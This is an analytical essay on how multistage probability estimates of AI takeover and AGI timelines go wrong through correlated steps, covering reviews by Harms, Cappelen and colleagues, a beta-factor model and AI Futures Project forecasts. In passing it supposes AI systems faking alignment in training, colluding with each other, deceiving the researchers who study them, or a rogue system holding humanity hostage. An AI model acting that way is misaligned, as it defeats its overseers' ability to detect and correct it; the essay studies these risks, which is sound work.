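Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose review gave Carlsmith's argument 30%, had a related complaint. Players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly sure to win. Lifland argued that forecasters should likewise ask what a safe position for humanity would look like and how likely we are to reach it. Carlsmith's premises tend to lead the reader to picture one AI system, or a few, and ask whether it takes power, but safety requires a state in which nobody deploys a system that does.

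Suppose 20 developers each have a 95% chance of never deploying such a system. A reader who considers only one developer sees a 5% risk. If the developers' outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. But if they all rely on the same safety method, which works for all of them or for none, the chance that all 20 succeed is still 95%. Lifland's argument is stronger the more the developers differ in their methods and in how careful they are.

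Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys these systems is important, but didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would bring in misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of those risks were out of scope, and suggested using both framings and reconciling the results.

### Twenty-four changes at once

Pessimists sometimes use long lists too. In an online dialogue between two fictional characters, the pessimist Doomimir argues that AI will at some point go from weak enough that humans can correct it to strong enough that a mistake is fatal. Doomimir says that if two dozen things change at that point, humans won't anticipate and solve all of them on the first try.

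Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If humans have a 95% chance of handling each of 24 changes, and the changes are independent, the chance of handling them all is 0.95^24, or 29%. For a 90% chance overall, they would need a 99.6% chance on each change. Simplicia thinks the need for such an extreme number suggests that the changes aren't independent.

Simplicia compares this to programs that generate images from text. Such programs exist, although a sceptic could once have argued that they would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together and so on, and that nobody could get all of that right. That argument would have failed because the problems weren't independent. Doomimir replies only that the question is stupid.

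A reader gave a better answer, noting that developers didn't get image generators right on the first try. The early ones made bizarre pictures, which did no particular harm, and developers slowly improved them. So the comparison supports Simplicia on whether the problems are connected, but not on whether humans can solve them without practice.

Another reader pointed out that past success can mean different things. If a team dealt with problems A, B and C only after each had occurred, it is less likely to prevent problem D, which is bad news if D is fatal. A team that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. A forecaster who assumes that the earlier stages went well therefore also has to consider how they went well.

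### Five protections and a 2.6% risk

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a multistage estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. The review lists five things that could each prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what humans want. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, checked with the blogger what each of the five meant and then wrote a long reply.

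| Protection | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| AI misbehaves alarmingly first, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Even hostile superintelligent AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

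Any one of the protections is enough for survival, so a takeover requires all five to fail. Bentham's Bulldog calls a 2.6% risk of takeover insanely high, but the book's authors believe the risk is far higher. The blogger points out that even someone who gave every protection a 90% chance of failing would put the risk at only 59%. By the same arithmetic, a 95% risk requires the protections to have an average failure chance of about 99%.

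Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each probability is conditional on the other protections having failed. The blogger also argues that Silver's estimate was different, because Trump was very likely to get through the remaining stages if he got through the first three. In the AI case, the blogger thinks it is still far from guaranteed that everyone dies, even if people build misaligned agents and get no warning.

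Harms replies that saying a number is conditional doesn't mean the forecaster has updated. He thinks all three of Yudkowsky's charges apply: missing routes, middling numbers and too little updating.

Harms mentions several routes to catastrophe that the five-stage argument leaves out, including people using AI to build weapons, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most others behave well, and humans gradually losing out to AI in economic competition. Bentham's Bulldog had covered some of these with a separate probability of about 8% for catastrophes that AI causes in other ways. If that figure doesn't overlap with the risk from the five-stage argument, the total risk is between 10% and 11%, and most of it comes from outside that argument. The rogue system is harder to set aside because the second and third protections seem to cover most AI systems but not all, and one exception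 could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Harms also objects to the review's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. An outside view starts from how similar cases usually turn out, instead of from the details of the case. Harms applies the idea to survival, where humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. If the chance of surviving each year is 99%, which might feel like a reasonable guess for a distant year such as 2093, the chance of surviving all hundred years is 37%. That implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

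We can calculate the error in the 99% for 2093 under simple assumptions. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The risk in the first year is 1%. Surviving 67 years would be evidence that the yearly risk is zero, so the risk in 2093 should be about 0.4%. The total risk over the century is 43%, compared with 63% if the yearly risk is kept at 1%. Failing to update therefore raises the estimated risk when the stages are years of survival, and lowers it when the stages are failed protections.

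Harms is less careful about the fourth protection. He splits it into five steps: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less for good. He calls 60% insanely overconfident, citing the blogger's own observation that five steps at 80% each multiply to about a third. But this is the same kind of argument he criticises. If governments have banded together against a frightening AI and won, a lasting ban is probably much more likely than it was at the start. Five steps at about 90% each are enough to give a 60% chance overall.

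### How much should the second safety method's 70% fall?

Harms's strongest objection is about the second and third protections, which both concern alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of achieving this, and gives better methods a 70% chance if ordinary training fails. These estimates imply a 91% chance that at least one of them will work.

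Harms asks why these are separate stages, since the reasons given for the two overlap. The review's list of better methods includes steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and training it in many different environments. But the third stage assumes that this sort of training has already failed, so the promise of such training can't be counted again.

Harms first took "ordinary training" to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. After a reader objected, he accepted that the blogger probably meant current methods in general, and that much of his criticism of RLHF might fail. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if current methods in general have failed, fewer of the reasons for optimism are left for the third stage.

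The other four numbers multiply to 8.64%, so it is easy to see what happens to the total when the second 70% changes:

| Chance that better methods work after ordinary training fails | Chance that either works | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 85% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 79% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 73% | 7.8% |
| 0% | 70% | 8.6% |

A simple model gives an idea of which row is reasonable. Suppose alignment is either easy, and each of the two methods works 90% of the time, or hard, and each works 10% of the time. If there is a 75% chance that it is easy, each method by itself has a 70% chance of working. If the first fails, the chance that alignment is easy drops from 75% to 25%, and the chance that the second works drops from 70% to 30%. The risk of takeover is then 6.0%, more than double the original figure.

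Bentham's Bulldog could reply that the better methods are good enough to have a 70% chance of working even after updating on the failure of ordinary training. In the same model, this holds if they succeed 98% of the time when alignment is easy and 61% of the time when it is hard, which gives them an 89% chance before anyone knows how ordinary training turned out. Anyone making such an estimate can check it by asking how likely the second method would be to work if they knew nothing about the first. An answer of 89% would be consistent with a real update, while 70% would mean that the first method's failure had not changed their estimate for the second.

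Even if the better methods had no chance of working, the total would only reach 8.6%. A much higher figure requires lower chances for the last two protections as well, and Harms thinks they should be lower. One reason the review gives for doubting that AI could win is that it might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. But that stage assumes that nobody has stopped the AI, and Harms asks why it would then need to hide them. If better methods have a 30% chance of working, shutting AI down a 30% chance and the last protection a 10% chance, the risk of takeover is 12%.

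The dependence could also go the other way. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, many AI systems may be visibly misbehaving, which would make an alarming incident more likely before any of them could take over. The 60% figure for shutting AI down might then be too low. The direction of the dependence turns on whether the methods fail visibly or only appear to work.

Harms would replace the five stages with two. People might not build superintelligent AI, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might turn out fine. He thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5% if people build it is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply that this risk is 2.9%, or 6.7% if the second 70% becomes 30%. That correction alone would raise the estimate above Harms's minimum, but it would still be far from the book's conclusion.

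### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) organise a similar list into four "survival stories": scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of doing so. They look thousands of years ahead. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not AI political control alone.

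Cappelen and colleagues picture the stories as layers of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each layer has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. They try this for several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
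|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper notes that the strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and 6,561 overall. The 6,561 is the difference in the chance of destruction, though the paper describes it as a difference in the chance of survival. The optimist's chance of survival, 99.99%, is only about three times the pessimist's 34%. The paper also says that giving every story a 25% chance leads to a 24% chance of destruction, but the correct figure is 0.75^4, or 32%.

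Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives the first two stories together an 80% chance. To keep the risk below 5%, they must give the last two together more than a 75% chance, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too confident given the problems they find with each. But many people would find 75% reasonable, so the conclusion depends on those problems, not the arithmetic.

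A commentary in the same journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this approach because Cappelen and colleagues start from destruction and ask what could save us, whereas people normally assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. Another critic in the journal objects that they haven't shown that powerful AI would get into a destructive conflict with humanity. This matters for the estimate because someone who doubts that there will be a conflict should give the "safe goals" story a high probability, however many problems the other stories have.

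Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent" in their introduction, but later grant that the challenges to safe goals and to oversight overlap to some extent. For example, an AI in conflict with humans over resources is both less likely to have safe goals and harder to control. If the moderate optimist lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25% for this reason, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%.

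They have a good analogy for the right question. Someone stranded on an island can be rescued by either of two boat companies. The relevant probability is that the second company sends a boat *if the first doesn't*. A storm that kept one boat in harbour would probably stop the other too, so this probability may be much lower than the second company's usual rate of sending boats.

### The beta-factor model

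Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of disaster can depend on whether safeguards fail together. Suppose developers use ten safety methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one method.

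Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate what happens in between, called the beta-factor model. They divide the failures of a part, such as a backup pump, into those that affect only that part and those with a common cause that disables every part of the same kind. Beta (β) is the share of failures with a common cause. If each part fails with probability q and there are n parts, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

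βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure. The second is the chance that every part happens to fail separately.

If two pumps each fail 10% of the time and β is 10%, a common cause disables both pumps 1% of the time. Each pump also fails independently 9% of the time, and the chance that both do so is 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.8%. In total, both pumps fail 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if all failures were independent. If one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 18%, not 10%.

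The effect is much larger with more parts:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two parts | Three parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a β of 1%, the risk for ten parts rises from one in ten billion to one in a thousand. Adding more parts of the same kind then barely reduces the risk further. Engineers get more protection by making the parts different, so that fewer causes can disable them all.

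The same formula shows how often the two alignment methods must fail together for the second method's chance of success to drop from 70% to 30% when ordinary training has failed. Ordinary training fails 30% of the time. If two-thirds of those failures have a cause that also defeats the better methods, that shared cause makes both fail 20% of the time. Each also fails separately 10% of the time, so both fail by coincidence another 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. Both therefore fail 21% of the time, which is 70% of the cases in which ordinary training fails, and the second method succeeds in the other 30%.

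Engineers can estimate β from records of how often similar parts have failed together, but nobody has such records for AI that could take over the world. The basic model assumes that a common cause disables every part, which is too pessimistic when a cause affects only some of them. More detailed versions use separate shares for causes that disable two parts, three parts and so on.

### Which alignment methods fail together?

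Without failure records, Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by going through seven alignment methods and asking which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The conditions are:

- Companies are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- AI systems start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
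- Training on a narrow task makes a system misbehave in many other areas, as has happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
- Judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- AI systems behave well in training but carry the wrong lessons over to new situations.

RLHF is one of the seven methods. Another, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human judges with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a system that correspond to ideas such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The last method, iterated amplification, has humans break hard tasks into easier ones for AI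 helpers and then trains new systems on the results.

Counting the conditions that Dung and Mai mark as a problem for both methods in a pair gives a rough measure of overlap:

| Pair of methods | Shared weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation | 6 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 |
| RLAIF and debate | 5 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
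| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap and fit easily into companies' existing AI training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A company that used all three would have far less protection than it might expect from three methods. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, but they knew of no highly capable system trained with debate, and nobody knows whether the two would work well together.

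These counts aren't probabilities, and one likely shared weakness can matter more than five unlikely ones. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is that systems might apply the wrong lessons to new situations. If there is a 10% chance that this happens and defeats both methods, the chance that both fail is at least 10%, even if each makes up for the other's remaining weaknesses. Dung and Mai think that all but one of the seven methods have this weakness. The ratings are their own judgements, based on the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory.

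Safeguards can also fail together for commercial reasons. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the technical problems, but both are expensive or likely to produce less capable systems. A company that rejects one for either reason would probably reject the other too, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as two separate chances of success.

How far Bentham's Bulldog's second 70% should fall therefore depends on what the better methods are. The review's list includes more reinforcement learning and more varied training, which share most of their weaknesses with the ordinary training that has already failed. It also includes lie detectors and other ways of reading what happens inside an AI, which are more likely to work where ordinary training didn't. But even these could fail for the same reason as ordinary training if the AI had learned early to deceive the people studying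 it.

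## Stage-by-stage forecasts of AI progress and takeoff

AI can only take over if it first becomes powerful enough to try. Carlsmith treated that as a single premise and gave it a 65% probability by 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, split a similar question into ten steps and got a probability of 0.4%.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. The tasks include physical work, so a cheap system that can't do plumbing repairs wouldn't qualify. Neither would a system that outperforms every scientist but costs $1,000 an hour.

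### Ten steps to 0.4%

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
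| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| 7. Problems caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Each of the last five numbers is the chance that an event doesn't delay transformative AGI past 2043, whether or not the event happens. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a 10% chance of one within 20 years. They give a 95% chance of avoiding a delay, which implies that about half of such depressions would push transformative AGI past 2043.

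They expected readers to bring up the multiple-stage fallacy. One of their replies is that the steps are generic, because any route to transformative AGI needs working software, affordable running costs, enough hardware and no disaster that stops the work. They also say that each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Sanders later explained that their forecast for chips and power would have been far below 46% without that condition. They think conditioning can also lower a probability, because progress towards AGI makes war and regulation more likely.

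A version of the table for 2100 comes to 41%. Its steps average 91% each, compared with 58% for 2043, so using ten steps didn't force the total to be tiny. The two totals imply that if transformative AGI arrives this century, there is only a 1% chance that it arrives by 2043, so the deadline accounts for nearly all of the confidence that it won't arrive by then.

### Overlapping steps

One critic couldn't work out what the 60% for algorithms referred to, because a clumsy algorithm may work with enough computing power and a very good one needs little. Sanders replied that the 60% is the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. On that reading, the first step already includes some of what the second and third are supposed to cover.

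The same critic noticed that one piece of evidence was supporting several steps. Sanders had cited self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite billions of dollars of investment, as a reason to doubt that AGI would learn quickly (step 2). But if the algorithms aren't good enough yet (step 1), or the cars have too little computing power (step 3), that already explains the slow progress, so the same evidence can't also count in full against step 2.

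This kind of list can give the wrong answer even when every conditional probability is right. Suppose AI progress is the sum of five independent quantities, each with a 50% chance of being above its average, and that AGI arrives if the sum is above average. The chance of that is 50%. A forecaster who requires all five quantities to be above average gets 1 in 32, or about 3%. Using conditional probabilities doesn't change this result, because the quantities are independent. The estimate is too low because it leaves out cases where a very good result in one quantity makes up for a poor result in another.

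I don't think this refutes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because they considered a wide range of possible computing needs when they estimated the 16% for running costs. But it is a good objection to treating "chips and power grow massively" as a requirement. If algorithms become efficient enough, existing factories might produce all the chips that AGI needs.

Running costs and chip production also share a cause. An AI that could do a worker's job for $25 an hour would give investors a very strong reason to pay for chip factories and power plants. Sanders agreed that the two are strongly correlated and said the 46% takes this into account.

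AI that speeds up research could affect nearly every step. Such AI might be too expensive to use in place of ordinary workers but still worth using to design better chips, robots and algorithms. Sanders doubted that this would help enough before AI was close to transformative. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, making labour four times as productive only doubles the speed of research, since 4^0.5 = 2. Sanders accepted that faster self-improvement would make their conditional probabilities look too low and too independent.

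### Steps in time and steps in logic

Another critic asked whether the last five steps come after the first five in time or only in the argument. The paper gives the first five a 1.1% chance of being complete by 2043. If they are, they were probably finished shortly before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic to derail anything, yet the paper gives derailment a 62% chance.

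Sanders replied that the derailments come earlier. The first five steps give the chance of success if nothing terrible happens, and the last five give the chance that nothing terrible happens. This division is coherent, and a pandemic in 2030 then counts as a derailment. But the critic pointed out that some reasons for expecting a derailment, such as AI helping someone create a pandemic, assume that AGI already exists.

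The condition should also affect the numbers for war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking mainly of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has grown massively, it has probably spread to other countries, and losing Taiwan would do less harm. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

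For readers who think some of the steps are really the same event, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. The table applies that rule to the disputed steps and also tries other changes:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Merge algorithms and learning speed | 0.7% |
| Merge running costs and chip production | 0.9% |
| Make both of those mergers | 1.4% |
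| Merge all five technical steps | 6.0% |
| Allow only one year in which a derailment could happen | 1.0% |
| Remove all five derailments | 1.1% |
| Merge all ten steps | 16% |

Merging is an extreme correction because it assumes that success at the least likely step guarantees success at the others. If the original estimates are already conditional, merging also corrects for the same dependence twice. Even so, the total can't exceed 16% unless the estimate for running costs changes.

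The 16% for running costs depends partly on how much computing a human brain does. Sanders said that lowering the estimate of the brain's computing by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. That change alone would bring the total to between 0.6% and 0.9%. If running costs were set at 36% and the five technical steps were also merged, the total would be 14%.

The list also includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. One critic proposed adding three events that could put AGI back on schedule: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive AI, and an economic boom. If each has a 5% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, which raises the overall estimate to between 14% and 15%. If each has a 1% chance, the overall estimate is still about 3%.

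Sanders said that they hadn't given these events explicit probabilities and that including them was very reasonable. The critic conceded that if AGI is late, it may be late by decades, in which case a boom that saves five years wouldn't help. The 5% figures illustrated how much the structure matters and were not derived from evidence.

### The ten steps in late 2026

The algorithms step looks much closer than it did in 2023. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone who expected AI to struggle with the hardest intellectual work should now be less confident about the remaining obstacles.

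But proving theorems isn't the same as doing nearly all jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, by 2030, yet he thinks current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work.

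This leaves open how quickly AI systems can learn. Current systems need far more data than people do, but many copies can learn at once. If a system needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person and 10,000 copies can practise in parallel, it finishes in a tenth of the time. Parallel practice works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Sanders gave swimming instruction as a harder case, because an instructor has to learn from real children and can't let any of them drown.

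Robots are further behind. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, so Erdil presumably thought they couldn't yet. Sanders had argued in 2023 that the hardware was inadequate, not only the software. If existing robots could do most physical jobs, companies could hire people abroad to operate them remotely for very low wages, but they rarely did.

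Nobody can yet test the $25 limit, because it applies to an AI that can do nearly all tasks. AI was already far cheaper than human writers for some kinds of text in 2023, but whether AI meets the limit depends on the cost of the hardest tasks. The step on chips and power is just as hard to judge, because how much production has to grow depends on how efficient the algorithms become.

The derailments can still happen at any time before 2043. If none occurs in the first three and a half of the 20 years, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of avoiding all five rises only from 38% to 45%. Regulation seems like a realistic possibility, since several of the forecasters who expect very fast progress are also calling for a pause. A treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down could delay transformative AGI past 2043 while making a war over it less likely, which would move the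 probabilities of two of the steps in opposite directions.

Treating steps 1 and 2 as certain now and leaving the other eight numbers unchanged raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%. That understates the effect of early progress. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the time needed to train an AGI, lower its costs and build robots for it, they had to allow for the algorithms arriving only a few years before the deadline. If the algorithms arrive in 2028, companies have 15 years for the rest. Raising the probability of low enough running costs to 50%, of enough robots and enough chips to 80% each, and of avoiding any derailment to 60% gives a total of 19%. These figures are only an illustration, but none of them is extreme.

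Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% forecast for transformative AGI by 2043 can't be scored yet. If it arrives by then, someone who gave it 30% will have assigned 75 times as much probability to the outcome as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If it doesn't, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will have assigned only 1.4 times as much probability to the outcome as the person who said 30%, who also thought it probably wouldn't arrive. Most of the steps can't be scored separately either, because each number applies only if the earlier steps succeeded.

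### Adding the times between milestones

Forecasts of takeoff usually predict when something will happen rather than whether it will. A forecaster may estimate how long it will take to get from AI that can write all of a company's code to AI that can do all of its research, and how long from there to superintelligence. The forecaster then adds the times together.

Dependence affects a sum differently from a product. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, however the parts are related. Correlation changes only the spread. For three gaps A, B and C:

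Var(A + B + C) = Var(A) + Var(B) + Var(C) + 2 × [Cov(A,B) + Cov(A,C) + Cov(B,C)]

Suppose each of the three gaps averages two years, with a standard deviation of one year and a roughly normal distribution, so the total averages six years. If the gaps are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance of the total is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.7 years. If the gaps are perfectly correlated, each covariance is 1, so the variance is 3 + 6 = 9 and the standard deviation is three years.

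| Correlation between gaps | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within 3 years | Chance of taking over 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 1.7 years | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6 years | 2.4 years | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 6 years | 3.0 years | 16% | 16% |

A forecaster who wrongly treats the gaps as independent will therefore give too little probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. This error matters most to people planning for a very fast takeoff, because they would underestimate its probability by a factor of about four.

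Forecasters often report medians, though, and correlation between gaps can change the median of their total. Suppose each of three gaps has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting six. The average total is nine years whether or not the gaps are correlated. If all three are short together or long together, the median total is three years. If they are independent, all three are short only 22% of the time, and the median total is eight years. Adding the medians of the separate gaps gives three years, which is correct if the gaps are all short or all long together but five years too short if they are independent.

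The most likely date can differ from the median for the same reason. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff during 2027 in *AI 2027*. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

### How the AI Futures Project handles dependence

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind that scenario, has since found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. This projection stretches the whole timetable by one factor, so it treats the gaps as perfectly correlated, with slow progress before the takeoff implying a slow takeoff too.

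That may be too simple, because different things can limit progress at different times. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further. Automated research would bring it forward. An update to the same post raised the pace to about 75% after more data came in by July 2026.

The group also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, that median had moved to November 2027. The August forecasts had very long tails. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would be after October 2070.

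*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version of the forecast with three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

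The result depends a lot on whether errors in the inputs push it in the same direction. Suppose the current speed-up could be 1.5 or 3, and the doubling time could be seven months or three and a half. A low speed-up with slow doubling gives 37 months, and a high speed-up with fast doubling gives 11. If the errors push in opposite directions, the result is 18 or 23 months, both close to the original 21.

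Both inputs rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their speed-up had grown from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff may exaggerate, but that doesn't necessarily distort both inputs. If the true gains above 1 were half as large as reported, they would still have grown 12-fold, so the doubling time would be the same. Exaggeration would distort both inputs if it had increased over time.

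Lifland and colleagues tried two other ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on the length of the tasks AI can complete and the other on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But each method only estimates how advanced AI has to be, and the same larger model converts that estimate into a date, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

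### A forecast conditioned on fast progress

The AI Futures Project's larger model simulates many futures, each with its own values for uncertain quantities. A value that speeds up AI research can therefore bring several milestones forward in the same simulation, so the forecasters don't have to estimate each gap separately.

It also lets them condition mechanically on new evidence. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and discarded the simulations that didn't match.

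In the remaining simulations, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Requiring the simulations to also match a lower figure of 1.2 for May 2026 made the forecast slower, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical in the simulations that only had to match 1.7 in November.

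This is the kind of updating that Yudkowsky says people fail to do. But the new forecast is based on a small and unusual group of simulations. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Surprising evidence may also mean that the model is wrong, and discarding simulations can't fix a mistake they all share. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes but reached no firm conclusions.

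They compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Projection of the speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
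| Projection of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods use data from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be. Overall, all the forecasters thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

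### The software feedback loop

Lifland and colleagues also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" happens. In that scenario, AI improves its own software, the better software does faster research, and the loop continues for a long time without any extra chips. The one-year figure does not measure how likely this scenario is.

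Such a loop would make the times between milestones strongly correlated. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 13 months. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, they take more than five years. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true shouldn't treat the ten doubling times as independent, because all but the first depend on the same unknown ratio.

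Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about this loop in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance (10–20% in his own words) that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil said that they differed mainly in how much they believed in the software-only singularity, and that the evidence didn't justify high confidence in it.

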